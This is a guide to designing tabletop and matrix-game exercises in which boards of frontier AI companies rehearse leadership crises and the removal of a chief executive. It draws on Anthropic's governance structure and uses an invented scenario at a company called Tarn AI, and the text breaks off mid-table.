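Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, enough to elect the other three directors. Issuing more Class A stock does not dilute that vote, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The founders' votes do not depend on their wealth either. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2 percent of the company before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting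 shares for its founders before the IPO*.

The Banzhaf index would give the founders' share all the power in a general vote and the public's 49.9 percent none. This is right only while the founders agree. If a majority of the remaining founders cannot settle on a position, their share generally follows the Class A vote, and public investors decide the result. An exercise therefore needs more than one person to play the founders.

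The trust has a majority of four seats out of seven, but one of the four belongs to a "designated" director, whose seat the trust doesn't fully control. If the trust elects that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and put the question to a staff vote, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, explains. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

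The trust can fill three board seats as it likes, the founders can normally fill three, and in a dispute the employees may decide the seventh. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's employees could at least vote on the seventh seat, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's staff did.

In late October the board had six members and an empty seat. The trust had apparently chosen three of them: Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The others were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, an investor. The trust had the right to choose a majority of the board but was not using it.

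A hypothetical vote on dismissing Dario Amodei would have been much like the one at OpenAI. With six directors present, four votes needed and the siblings presumably opposed, any one of the other four could have blocked it. If the trust filled the empty seat, any four of the five directors other than the siblings could dismiss him, so no single one of them could block it. If the seat stayed empty but Dario Amodei withdrew because of his conflict of interest, five directors would be present, and under Delaware's default rule the trust's three directors could dismiss him on their own. Anthropic's bylaws may set a different rule, so they are worth checking before the game.

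### Changing the trust

Shareholders may be able to change the trust. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) gives the threshold as 85 percent of voting power from November 2025. When loops read the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026, it contained no way for shareholders to override the trust. Any such power would have to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

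It is unclear whether the 85 percent threshold survived the listing. If it did, and if it counts votes in the same way as a general shareholder vote, the founders could block any change alone. To make one, they would need the support of

(85 − 50.1) / 49.9 ≈ 70 percent

of the Class A votes. That is difficult but not impossible, especially if the trust had just done something that badly hurt the share price. Amazon and Google would have no say unless the rules gave their non-voting shares a special vote on this question.

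*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another LessWrong post, argues more generally that a trust meant to resist people with huge financial incentives can easily end up too weak to do it. Anthropic's trust has not yet faced a public test of this. An exercise would be a cheap way to look for weaknesses, if the organiser has the trust agreement and not just summaries of it.

Anthropic has also arranged for its board to split into three groups serving three-year terms once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can remove directors on a board like this only for cause, such as misconduct, so investors would find it harder to force a quick change.

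### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent is Alphabet, and its leader can lose power without a board vote. On August 5, 2026, Pichai and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told staff that Hassabis would become chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and now reports to Pichai, but nobody replaced Hassabis as chief executive.

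Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that this moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California. One said Google had been shifting reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The engineers could be wrong about the motive, but the case still shows organisers that a struggle over a subsidiary may consist of small changes to who reports to whom, spread over months. An exercise that begins with an emergency board meeting would miss them. Players should also consider the power that Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have over Pichai. They hold about half of the company's shareholder votes, and Brin has returned to work on its AI models.

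At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns shares with ten votes each, which gave him about 61 percent of the votes in 2025. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX sold $75 billion of stock to the public that June, and Musk kept control through shares with extra votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the powers of Anthropic's founders with those of both men. Unlike Anthropic's founders, neither man shares the choice of directors with a trust or needs six co-founders to agree with him.

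The directors of either company could try to dismiss its founder, but he could use his votes to replace them, so a rehearsal of a boardroom coup would probably be short. A more useful rehearsal would start with the founder seriously ill and unable to vote his shares. The players would then have to find out who is entitled to vote them, which the directors may never have asked.

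## Designing the exercise: format, roles, clock and rulings

The designer should settle what the exercise has to find out before casting the parties on the power map. NATO Allied Command Transformation tells its wargame teams to do no further design work until the sponsor, the person who commissioned the game, can name a problem for it to address. The command also recommends at most three or four objectives.

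"Are we ready for a leadership crisis?" is too vague a question to design an exercise around, so the board of Tarn AI, the invented company, could ask something narrower. A discussion is enough to establish who may promise the largest customer that its contract is safe, but testing how quickly the board could find an interim chief executive after its first choice refused requires a participant who is free to refuse the job.

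### Choosing a format

Five formats are worth considering. In a pre-mortem, a method that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, group members imagine that their plan has failed badly, and each writes down the reasons before anyone speaks. In free role-play, which includes simulated interaction, people act out the parties with hardly any rules. The other three are the tabletop exercise, the matrix game and a simulation that AI agents play many times.

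| Format | Players | Players' time | Preparation | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-mortem | 3 to 8 | 1 hour | An hour or two | Reasons a plan might fail | How opponents would react to each other |
| Tabletop exercise | 10 to 16 | 2 hours | Several days | Gaps in a plan, unclear authority | Whether the plan survives resistance |
| Matrix game | 8 to 20 | Half a day to a day | Two to four weeks | Moves and countermoves among several parties | How likely an outcome is |
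| Free role-play | 4 to 10 a session | 1 to 2 hours a session | About 50 hours for ten sessions | The likely decision in a two-sided dispute | A reliable forecast for a dispute among many parties |
| Repeated AI simulation | None | None | Weeks to build and check, then little per run | Moves that the planners missed | How likely real people are to make them |

Most of these figures are rough estimates for planning. The 50 hours is Kesten Green's estimate, and the size and length of the tabletop exercise come from *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). It describes an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, whose players included current and former officials and did not have to prepare. RAND ran the same scenario four times, with a different group each time, and note-takers recorded every session so that the researchers could compare them. A company has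 only one board, but it can try out a scenario on former directors first.

Participants' time is usually a bigger constraint than money. The Ministry of Defence describes wargames as cheap to set up but demanding of decision-makers' time. A two-hour tabletop exercise for 16 people takes 32 person-hours, or about four working days. A day-long matrix game for the same group takes 16 working days, so a board should be sure that it needs the longer format.

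A tabletop exercise suits questions about procedure better than it suits a power struggle. Brown (2026), in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, recommends using one to test when staff must report an AI failure to the board, how committees decide and whether the documents are ready. But *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024) cites an earlier complaint that such exercises poorly reflect uncertain problems with no obvious solution. One remedy was for organisers to define in advance the behaviour they hope to observe. At Tarn, that might be a director asking, before voting on the dismissal, who will run the company that night.

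Free role-play is a good way to find out what the designer has left out. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes more than 30 games about the future of AI. In some, the players chose their own roles and could do anything they had time for. In others, the facilitator listed the roles and asked players to read up on them. Intelligence Rising, the AI race game, was also unstructured at first, and its designers added rules in 2019. A board could likewise start with one loose session, see which parties the players keep trying to phone, and then run a matrix game in which people play those parties.

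AI simulations are fast, but their results need careful checking. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews evidence that language models resemble people on average but become more deterministic as they grow more capable. A thousand runs of a strong model may therefore produce fewer different ideas than a designer expects. Models also differ in how they play. In an earlier study summarised in *AI Arms and Influence*, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when this was disastrous. If Gemini plays the investor and an OpenAI model plays the board, the investor may win for reasons unrelated to Tarn, so the designer should swap the models between roles and run the simulation again.

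It also helps to have people play the same game as the AI models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a bargaining game among AI models over Greenland. It had no human players for comparison, which the paper calls the most important thing to add.

These formats work well in sequence. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* recommends a series of increasingly complex exercises, each building on the one before. A pre-mortem could find the obvious gaps in Tarn's succession plan, and a tabletop exercise could settle who does what. The directors would then not have to spend a day-long game finding basic problems, such as a missing phone number for the finance chief.

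### Casting

A chief executive should normally play herself in a rehearsal of a safety shutdown, because she would have to carry out the real one. An exercise about her own dismissal is different, because the other players will be careful about what they say in front of her.

A business wargame that the Ministry of Defence describes shows both a drawback and a benefit of having the boss present. At the end of the Cold War, the American arms manufacturer FMC tested a merger with a division of General Dynamics, which it had been discussing for more than two years. The players could not reach a deal and concluded that another company would be a better partner. FMC's forceful head disagreed and had them replay the game several times with different assumptions, with the same result. When he finally asked why nobody had told him the merger was such a dumb idea, an employee answered that it was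 because the idea was his.

His staff had evidently kept quiet for a long time, which is a reason to keep a chief executive out of the room. But watching the plan fail repeatedly changed his mind, and a written report might not have. For a dismissal exercise, a reasonable compromise is to tell the chief executive that it will happen and why, keep her out of the session, and show her afterwards what it revealed about the succession plan. Hiding the exercise from her makes sense only if the directors have serious concerns about her. In that case they are preparing a real decision, and they should talk to a lawyer before assigning roles.

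Directors should first play the roles of their opponents. A director who has spent two hours as an ousted chief executive trying to win the job back will know where the board's plan is weak. If the purpose is training, the directors also need to practise their own jobs, preferably on another day, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players were bad at switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

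Directors on the same team still need room to disagree. George Mason University's *GAME RULES Kaliningrad 2018* (2018), written for a student matrix game about the Baltic, allows for this by giving each team goals that only its members know and each player personal goals that are secret from teammates. A different member speaks for the team each round, so its position can shift with the speaker. At Tarn, the board's team might want an orderly handover, while one director privately wants the top job and another mainly wants to avoid being sued.

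The staff need at least two players, because with only one they would always be united. The two could perhaps be a senior researcher with an offer from a rival and an engineer whose shares will be worth nothing if the company collapses. Whoever plays the main investor should have negotiated for investors and know what the contract allows. The rival's player needs a hiring budget and permission to make the kind of offer Microsoft made to OpenAI's staff.

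Two people in another room could play reporters, customers and anyone else the players decide to call, so the press does not need a full team. They would work like the "simulation cell" in FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, whose members feed events into an exercise. They should answer as the people they are playing would, without volunteering help.

Practitioners disagree about how expert the players must be. NATO Allied Command Transformation wants qualified people and sees little evidence that uninformed ones produce valuable insights. But Green's student role-players were novices, and they forecast decisions well. A forecasting exercise can probably use capable outsiders who have read a good briefing, but a test of Tarn's cloud contract needs someone who understands such contracts.

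### Private information, injects and the clock

Each player should receive a page with a goal, a few powers from the power map and at least one fact the others do not know. Tarn's finance chief might know that the company has six weeks of cash left, and the investor might know that its own board wants to sell. These facts give the players a reason to talk to each other and let the organiser see whether the right person asks the right question in time. *Crisis-Bench* (2026), an AI simulation of corporate public-relations crises, similarly gives its main player separate sets of public and private facts.

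Injects work best when the players have to respond to them. "A reporter will publish at 6 p.m. that the chief executive lied about a safety test, and wants a comment" makes the board decide whether to confirm, deny or say nothing. "The press is interested" is weaker because it doesn't require a decision. The Ministry of Defence warns against scripting the story in advance, so the organiser should hold back an inject if the players have already created the same problem.

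RAND's exercise shows how to force a decision before the facts are known. The players, acting as senior US officials, first learned of a huge cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, with no indication of who was behind it. They wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Some wanted to mobilise against China if it was responsible, but they would need its help if the attacker was an AI. They learned that AI agents were responsible only in the second turn, set a week later.

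A board exercise can do the same with an accusation. In the first turn, Tarn's directors receive a memo alleging that the chief executive hid a failed safety test. The engineer who ran the test is on a flight until the next morning, and the memo will leak that night. When the engineer lands, her account supports only half of the memo. The organiser should decide what happened before the game begins and keep to it. Otherwise the umpire will be tempted to make the directors' guess right or wrong after the fact.

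Turns can cover short periods at first and longer ones later. In a five-day crisis, the first two turns might each cover three hours, and later ones half a day or a night. The George Mason rules allow 15 minutes for negotiation between rounds, and much of a boardroom fight would take place in that time. They also give Russia two turns a round because it is powerful and close to the region. A dismissed chief executive could similarly have two turns for each of the board's, because he or she can make calls without consulting a committee.

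Deadlines work better when they are enforced. If the board has 12 minutes to answer a reporter and is still arguing when time runs out, the story appears without its comment. The organiser should not reveal which turn is the last, so that players don't turn ruthless at the end.

### Ruling on moves

Many decisions in a board exercise need no ruling. In *Kazhdyy Gorod*, an introductory matrix game about unrest in an invented city, players may not argue that another player agrees to something, because they can ask that player directly.

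Suppose that on the evening of the dismissal at Tarn, the chief executive's player wants the company's cloud supplier to demand payment in advance, which would frighten the directors. Nobody is playing the supplier, so the umpire has to rule on whether it makes the demand. *Kazhdyy Gorod* allows the player one action a turn, backed by reasons.

She gives three reasons. The contract lets the supplier demand this when the chief executive leaves, Tarn already owes the supplier for two months of computing, and the supplier's boss is her friend. The umpire accepts the contract and the debt but rejects the friendship, because Tarn's chair knows the man equally well. The board's player replies that the supplier would not risk losing a large customer, and that its lawyers could hardly approve a notice in one evening. The umpire rejects the first point because other AI developers are waiting for the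 same machines, but accepts the second.

That leaves two reasons for and one against, a net score of +1. The player rolls two dice, adds 1 and needs a total of at least 7. She must therefore roll 6 or more, which happens in 26 of the 36 combinations, or 72 percent of the time. The table shows the chance for other scores.

| Net reasons in favour | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
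| Chance of success | 28% | 42% | 58% | 72% | 83% | 92% |

The chief executive's player rolls a 2 and a 3, which makes 6 with the bonus, and fails. The umpire uses the accepted objection to explain the result, saying that the supplier wants to send the notice but its lawyers have not finished. The board has one night to find the cash or call the supplier. If it does neither, she can try again in the morning without that objection, with an 83 percent chance of success.

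The ruling depends heavily on which reasons the umpire accepts, even though the dice make it look impartial. If he had counted the friendship, the first attempt would have had an 83 percent chance and her roll would have succeeded. He should therefore write down why he accepted or rejected each reason. The rules also favour whoever is acting, because a move with evenly balanced arguments succeeds 58 percent of the time. *Kazhdyy Gorod* suggests 10 or more on three dice as an even chance, but the chance of that is 62.5 percent. An even chance requires 11 or more.

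Sometimes two players want opposite things from the same party. *free engle matrix games*, a website about the original form of the game, describes a roll-off for this. Each player rolls for their own version of events, and those who pass stay in the competition. A roll-off is quick, but a board will probably learn more if the umpire has both sides argue first.

A designer could do without dice. Fixed rules would need data that nobody has, but an expert, such as a former cloud executive, could decide what happens. This is fast and may be the best-informed option, provided the players trust the expert. Mouat (2025), in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, a lecture for the UK Defence Academy, also lists "Senior Officer Present" among the methods in use. In a boardroom, this would mean letting the chair decide, which is a bad idea if the chair is also playing. Mouat notes that some people associate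 dice with childish games or gambling, and that chance can distract from leaders' decisions when those decisions matter most. He also recommends asking players for percentages, since people mean different things by "likely".

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) gives some idea of how much the ruling method matters. It had AI models rule on 378 player actions from nine games of an AI safety exercise, using different methods but the same dice rolls. Rerunning a model changed 3 to 6 percent of the results when it could only adjust a difficulty set by a rulebook, and 14 to 16 percent when it set the difficulty by its own judgement. The games averaged 42 actions each, so a rerun would change one to three results per game with the rulebook and about six under free judgement.

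Epstein measured how consistent the rulings were, but consistent rulings can still be wrong. The players also followed a script, so early rulings could not change later moves. In a live game, a single ruling on whether the finance chief takes the job might determine everything after it.

Mouat and Epstein both describe a method that suits such important rulings. Everyone writes down the odds separately, all reveal them at once, and the umpire uses the median. If five people write 30, 40, 50, 70 and 80 percent, the supplier has a 50 percent chance of demanding payment. The organiser should also record the spread, because a spread this wide shows the board that its own people disagree about what the supplier would do. But the spread may not show which rulings are unreliable. It did not when Epstein had four AI models rule as a panel. For the one or two rulings that decide a game, the organiser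 can play on from the result and later spend half an hour playing out the opposite outcome.

### Plots, leaks and lessons for the wrong people

A board that rehearses dismissing its chief executive can look as if it is plotting to dismiss her, and sometimes it is. The best protection is to start the exercises before there is a dispute. A board that rehearses the sudden loss of its chief executive every year, under a policy she has seen, can vary the cause between illness, resignation and dismissal. If it holds its first exercise a month after a quarrel with her, people will assume that the quarrel prompted it.

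A leak could do damage even if the exercise was innocent. Staff might look for other jobs, and the chief executive might call investors. If the company's shares are publicly traded and the directors are seriously considering a dismissal, anyone who knows may be barred from trading. The organiser should keep the cast small, collect the briefing papers at the end and prepare a short, true statement about the purpose of the exercise. If that statement would be embarrassing to publish, the board should reconsider the exercise.

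An exercise can also teach one faction how to win. Suppose Tarn's three-director majority plays without the other two and discovers that the finance chief's refusal would defeat it. The majority might quietly promise him a bonus, solving its own problem but leaving the company's succession plan as weak as before. If all five directors play, the minority also learns about the weakness, but the board can agree to name a second and third candidate. It is safer to share a weakness with everyone who has a duty to fix it, though players can keep their negotiating tactics private.

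### When lawyers can keep the records private

A lawsuit made the texts and emails from OpenAI's crisis public, and a lawsuit could also expose an exercise's papers. US law offers two main protections, but inviting a lawyer to the exercise does not guarantee either.

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers, but the other side can still ask about the underlying facts. A lawyer's memo on whether Tarn's board needs two days' notice to dismiss someone would normally qualify. Notes on how to calm the staff are business advice, even if a lawyer wrote them.

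Most exercises combine legal advice with other purposes, and courts differ on when attorney-client privilege covers such a mix. In 2014, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., asked whether legal advice was one of the significant purposes of a company's internal investigation. In 2021, the federal appeals court that covers California, home to several frontier AI developers, asked whether legal advice was the primary purpose, which is a harder test to meet. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the California case but dismissed it in 2023 without settling the question. State courts apply their own rules.

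The other protection, the work-product doctrine, covers material prepared because of an expected lawsuit. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though a law firm had commissioned it. The bank already had a contract with the consultant for similar work and could not show that the report would have been different without the prospect of litigation. Making an exercise an annual routine helps it look innocent, but a routine exercise would probably fail the same test.

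Privilege is also less useful in a fight over control because it belongs to the company. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985), the Supreme Court held that new managers take over a company's privilege, including the power to waive it. If a dismissed chief executive returns with a friendly board, that board can release the legal advice behind her dismissal.

She may not have to wait that long if she is a director. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), a Delaware court held that a board generally cannot withhold from a director the legal advice it received while he served. Exceptions include cases where the board has openly formed a special committee with its own lawyer, or where the director already knows that he and the board are opponents. A secret exercise run by the company's usual lawyers would fit neither exception well. Shareholders who accuse directors of breaching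 their duties may also get to see privileged papers if a Delaware court finds good cause.

Sharing papers with outsiders usually gives up attorney-client privilege. A narrow exception covers consultants whom a lawyer needs to give legal advice, but a former journalist hired to play the press is unlikely to qualify. Deleting everything isn't a solution either, because once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must keep relevant records, and a court can punish it for destroying them. Ilya Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email, and lawyers still questioned him about it under oath.

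The organiser should write every page assuming that a hostile lawyer may read it aloud. Legal questions can go to the lawyers in a separate memo, and the exercise's record should cover only faults that the company can fix. For example, it is useful and harmless to record that "the succession plan names only one person". The record should leave out a statement like "everyone agreed that she would lie", which could do harm, has no use, and describes a player's performance rather than the real chief executive. A company planning an exercise about a live dispute needs advice from a lawyer who knows the rules in its state.

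### Outside hosts and fictional companies

An outside host, such as a university or research institute, can supply an umpire whose job does not depend on the chief executive. It can also mix people from several companies, so that no one has to play a colleague. RAND's players represented a government post without having to imitate anyone who had held it, and a host could treat the post of chief executive the same way. But the host and the other players are outsiders, so it is hard to keep anything they see privileged, and they should therefore work with invented facts or public documents.

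Using a fictional company makes the exercise look less like a plot and makes a leak less harmful, as long as people can't tell which real company it is based on. If it has seven founders, a trust that elects most of its directors and a chief executive whose sister is president, people will recognize it as Anthropic.

Some realism is lost. Players who do not know the finance chief cannot guess whether he would refuse the job, and directors can dismiss an unwelcome result by saying that their own company is different. This may matter less than it seems. Epstein reports a survey he helped to write, in which 16 experts on crisis exercises agreed on 29 of 40 features. They agreed that clear objectives, good facilitation and a proper debriefing were important, but did not agree that close realism was essential. Their opinion is reasonable for training, where the aim is to practise deciding under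 pressure.

A fictional company is less convincing for testing a plan, because a small detail of the real rules can decide who wins. A company can often combine the advantages of fictional and real settings by inventing the people and the scandal while copying its real voting thresholds, notice periods and contract clauses. The copied rules may let a reader identify the company, so this version should stay in-house. If Tarn's bylaws require four directors for a quorum, the fictional company's should too, and one of the players should be free to skip the board meeting.

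## Rehearsing the removal of a chief executive

Many boards already practise losing a chief executive, but usually to illness or death. On November 2, 2023, fifteen days before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, 30 company directors took part in an exercise of this kind in Silicon Valley. Five groups of six each acted as the board of a large public company whose fictional chief executive announced that an unexpected health problem would soon force him to resign. According to Foley & Lardner, a law firm that helped to host the event, the moderator added complications as the groups worked, such as pending investigations and the merits of particular successors.

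The session produced sensible advice: support the chief executive, follow the succession plan, put out a clear statement and prevent leaks. But this advice suits a chief executive who wants the handover to succeed. OpenAI's directors also had a successor and a statement ready, and neither helped much once Altman tried to get his job back.

The exercise was for members of the Northern California chapter of the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD). The chapter's *The Modern Crisis Landscape* describes another simulation, about AI, cyberattacks and physical threats. Its lessons include deciding in advance who can authorise what in a crisis, but they don't cover what to do when two people claim the same authority.

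Some guidance does cover dismissal. The National Academy of Human Resources lists termination alongside death and sudden resignation in its emergency checklist. A dismissal can go smoothly. When McDonald's fired Steve Easterbrook in 2019 over a relationship with an employee, the board immediately promoted a successor it had ready, according to Corporate Board Member's *Vanishing Act In The Corner Office*. The directors could explain their decision in one sentence because Easterbrook had broken a company rule.

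### Plans that nobody has tried

The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to adopt and disclose policies on emergency succession, according to Spencer Stuart, an executive search firm. NYSE (2026) exempts founder-controlled companies from some governance rules, but not this one. However, a company can meet the requirement without testing its policy. The rule also does not cover some frontier AI developers. OpenAI has not listed its shares, and Anthropic (2026) announced in November that its shares would trade on Nasdaq.

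Written plans are common among public companies. Morrison (2023), in *Society Members Speak! CEO Succession Planning*, reported that 80 percent of public companies in one survey had an emergency succession plan. In an undated Spencer Stuart survey, 58 percent of public companies and 25 percent of private ones had one.

Fewer companies test their plans. Deloitte's *Crisis management and the board* (2026) covers 76 public and 17 private companies. Among those with a formal crisis plan, 57 percent of large public companies and 25 percent of mid-sized ones reviewed and tested it at least every two years. Only 18 percent of large companies and 35 percent of mid-sized ones had a plan covering executive misconduct or a leadership crisis. Fewer than one in ten companies said their full board took part in crisis exercises. The respondents came from a governance association, so the average company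 may be less prepared.

Asking each director separately to name the emergency successor is an easy first test of a succession plan. Directors & Boards' *Taking the Emergency out of CEO Emergency Succession* describes a regional bank where all 11 directors said they had an emergency plan. When asked who the successor was, they gave three different names.

### Starting facts and roles

The following exercise is a matrix game for Tarn AI, and all its facts and numbers are invented. Tarn is a private company with 400 staff, including the 100 researchers and engineers who build its models. Shareholders elect its five directors, and the chief executive is not one of them. Three votes are enough to dismiss her, but the bylaws require four directors for a quorum. The succession plan names only the finance chief.

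Tarn's staff are due to sell $300 million of shares to outside investors the following Friday. The buyers can withdraw if the chief executive leaves.

On Friday afternoon the directors receive a memo that accuses the chief executive of hiding a failed safety test from them and of ordering engineers to delete the results. Only the first allegation is true. The results are still in Tarn's records, so a director who asks for them can confirm the failure within an hour.

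| Role | Players | Private aim | Private fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair and two other directors | 3 | Remove the chief executive and keep Tarn working; one also wants her job | No outside candidate could start within a month |
| Two dissenting directors | 2 | Hold a full inquiry before any permanent change | From Saturday, they know the board has no quorum if both stay away |
| Chief executive | 1 | Return, or leave with the research team | The rival would hire her |
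| Finance chief | 1 | Keep Tarn solvent and his own shares valuable | Tarn has six weeks of cash |
| Head of research | 1 | Keep training on schedule | She knew about the failed test |
| Staff | 2 | One wants the chief executive back; the other wants the share sale to go ahead | The first has an offer from the rival; the second owes a large tax bill |
| Main investor | 1 | Protect the investment without a public fight | Its own board wants to sell |
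| Rival developer | 1 | Hire Tarn's researchers | It has money for 60 of them |

The head of research looks like the obvious second choice for interim chief, so the scenario has her know that the chief executive hid the test and keep quiet about it. A board that appoints her in a hurry may not find this out first.

An exercise for a company like Anthropic would also need someone to play its trust. According to Lichtenberg, the trust had four trustees and an empty seat in October. The trustees included a physicist and a former head of the Federal Reserve, so the players would have to consider how quickly four people with other jobs could meet.

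### Five days in eight turns

The game's story runs from Friday to Tuesday, as the OpenAI crisis did. Playing it takes four hours, in eight turns of 30 minutes each. Only the organiser sees this table.

| Turn | Inject | Decision | What observers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Friday, 1 to 4 p.m. | The memo arrives. The engineer who ran the test is on a flight, and a reporter has a copy. | Dismiss the chief executive, suspend her or wait | Whether anyone asks for the test result, or asks who will run Tarn that night |
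| 2. Friday, 4 to 7 p.m. | The reporter will publish at 7 p.m. and wants the board's explanation. | What reason to give, and whom to tell first | The time and order of every call |
| 3. Friday night | Tarn's bank asks who can now approve payments. | Who will be interim chief, and on what terms | Whether that person clearly says yes |
| 4. Saturday | The engineer lands and confirms only the first allegation. | Whether to correct the public statement | Whether the directors defend the false allegation |
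| 5. Sunday morning | The share buyers ask whether the sale is still on. | What to tell staff about their shares | Each promise, and who had authority to make it |
| 6. Sunday night | The rival offers jobs and matching shares to Tarn's researchers. | Make a counter-offer, negotiate or hold firm | How many people sign the staff's letter |
| 7. Monday | The letter gives the board until noon on Tuesday to bring her back. | Whether to reverse the dismissal | Whether the directors keep to conditions they wrote beforehand |
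| 8. Tuesday | The investor's lawyers send a draft deal: she returns and three directors resign. | Accept, amend or refuse | Whether anyone still mentions the failed test |

If the directors choose to wait in the first turn, the story appears anyway, and the chief executive learns that three of them wanted her out. The organiser then asks them again whether to dismiss her. If they still decline, the organiser records that and has them play the remaining turns as if they had voted three to two for dismissal.

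### The choices that matter most

On Friday, the directors need to give a public reason for the removal that will still be true on Saturday. If they publish both allegations, the chief executive's player can attack the false one and ignore the other. If they say only that they have lost confidence in her, staff and reporters will guess at the reason. After checking the records, they could say that she did not tell them about a failed safety test and that they are investigating why.

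They could also suspend her during the investigation. *A Playbook for Unplanned CEO Transitions*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says that it is often unclear whether a scandal is serious enough to justify replacing a chief executive, and that boards should reconsider as they learn more. Suspension gives the board time to do this, but it also gives her several days to organise her return while she still holds the title.

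Each person told in advance might leak the news. If each has, for example, a 5 percent chance of doing so, telling six people creates a 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 percent chance of a leak. The board should therefore start with the people whose surprise would do the most damage. It should tell the interim chief first, because without one it has no replacement to announce. The main investor and the cloud supplier could hear an hour before the staff, and the staff should hear from the company before they hear from a reporter.

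In an NACD survey, 71 percent of respondents said that in the past year their boards had identified an interim chief executive for emergencies. That person may not have agreed to serve, or even know they were chosen. Spencer Stuart's *Don't Wait to Prepare for an Emergency Succession* (2021) advises boards not to tell the executive they have chosen, because doing so can put pressure on that person and disrupt the team. This advice is reasonable if the chief has a heart attack, since most executives would probably agree to help, but it is risky if the board dismisses the chief, because the chosen executive may refuse or even work to bring the old chief back.

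The same guide, in a version published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, recommends that the chief executive and the board agree on the emergency plan. But a chief executive who has agreed to the plan will know from it whom to call first after being dismissed.

Tarn's board could avoid both problems by asking several executives every year whether they would serve as interim chief after a death, a resignation or a dismissal they disagreed with. This would identify likely refusals without revealing whom the board prefers or suggesting that it is planning anything. The directors should also ask who would do the interim chief's normal work. In Corporate Board Member's *From Reactive to Predictive*, Jennifer Tejada, who runs the software company PagerDuty, complains that "all the emergency backups have day jobs". Tarn's finance chief would find it hard to set aside his normal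 work because he has six weeks to find more cash.

**What staff hear about their shares.** On Friday night, many of Tarn's staff will want to know whether they will still be paid for their shares the following week. The board cannot promise this, because the buyers can withdraw. It can say that it supports the sale, has asked the buyers to confirm by Monday, and will not let anyone lose a place in the sale for criticising the board. "Nothing has changed" would be false, and a staff player who has read the contract will point this out.

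Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of its shares when it went public, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That averages about $44 million each, though individual holdings surely vary a lot. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. If the board had dismissed the chief executive in the week of the listing, thousands of employees would have had a financial reason to object, whatever they thought of him.

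Before the first turn, each director should write down what would persuade him or her to reinstate the chief executive. Evidence that she did not hide the test would be a good reason, because it would show that the board was wrong. A mass resignation would be a different kind of reason, because the board might have been right about her and still be unable to run the company without her. A director might write, "I would negotiate if more than 60 of the 100 researchers had accepted other jobs." It will be much harder to choose that number calmly by Monday, when the directors have a letter in front of them.

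### Ruling on a staff revolt

When the letter starts to circulate, the umpire has to decide how many people sign it. The umpire can use the model in sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which covers riots, strikes and other situations in which people look at what others are doing before they join in. In the model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does.

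Suppose Tarn's 100 researchers have thresholds from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 signs without waiting for anyone. That signature is enough for the person with threshold 1 to sign, those two signatures are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would still sign, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two signatures, so the letter would stop at one. The two groups are almost identical, but an outsider would probably conclude that the first group was furious and the second was content.

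In general, if r(t) is the share of people who have signed by round t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

where F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. The letter stops spreading when a round adds nobody.

A rival's job offer lowers thresholds because signing is less risky for people who have somewhere else to go. In the group that stopped at one signature, all 100 people would sign if everyone's threshold fell by one. A share sale that depends on the chief executive's return also lowers thresholds, because people have more to gain from getting her back.

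Real thresholds are more likely to cluster around an average, so the next table assumes they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. It also assumes the rival's offer lowers the average by 4, doubt about the share sale lowers it by 3, and a good explanation from the board raises it by 1.

| Situation | Average threshold | People who sign |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal only | 28 | 0 |
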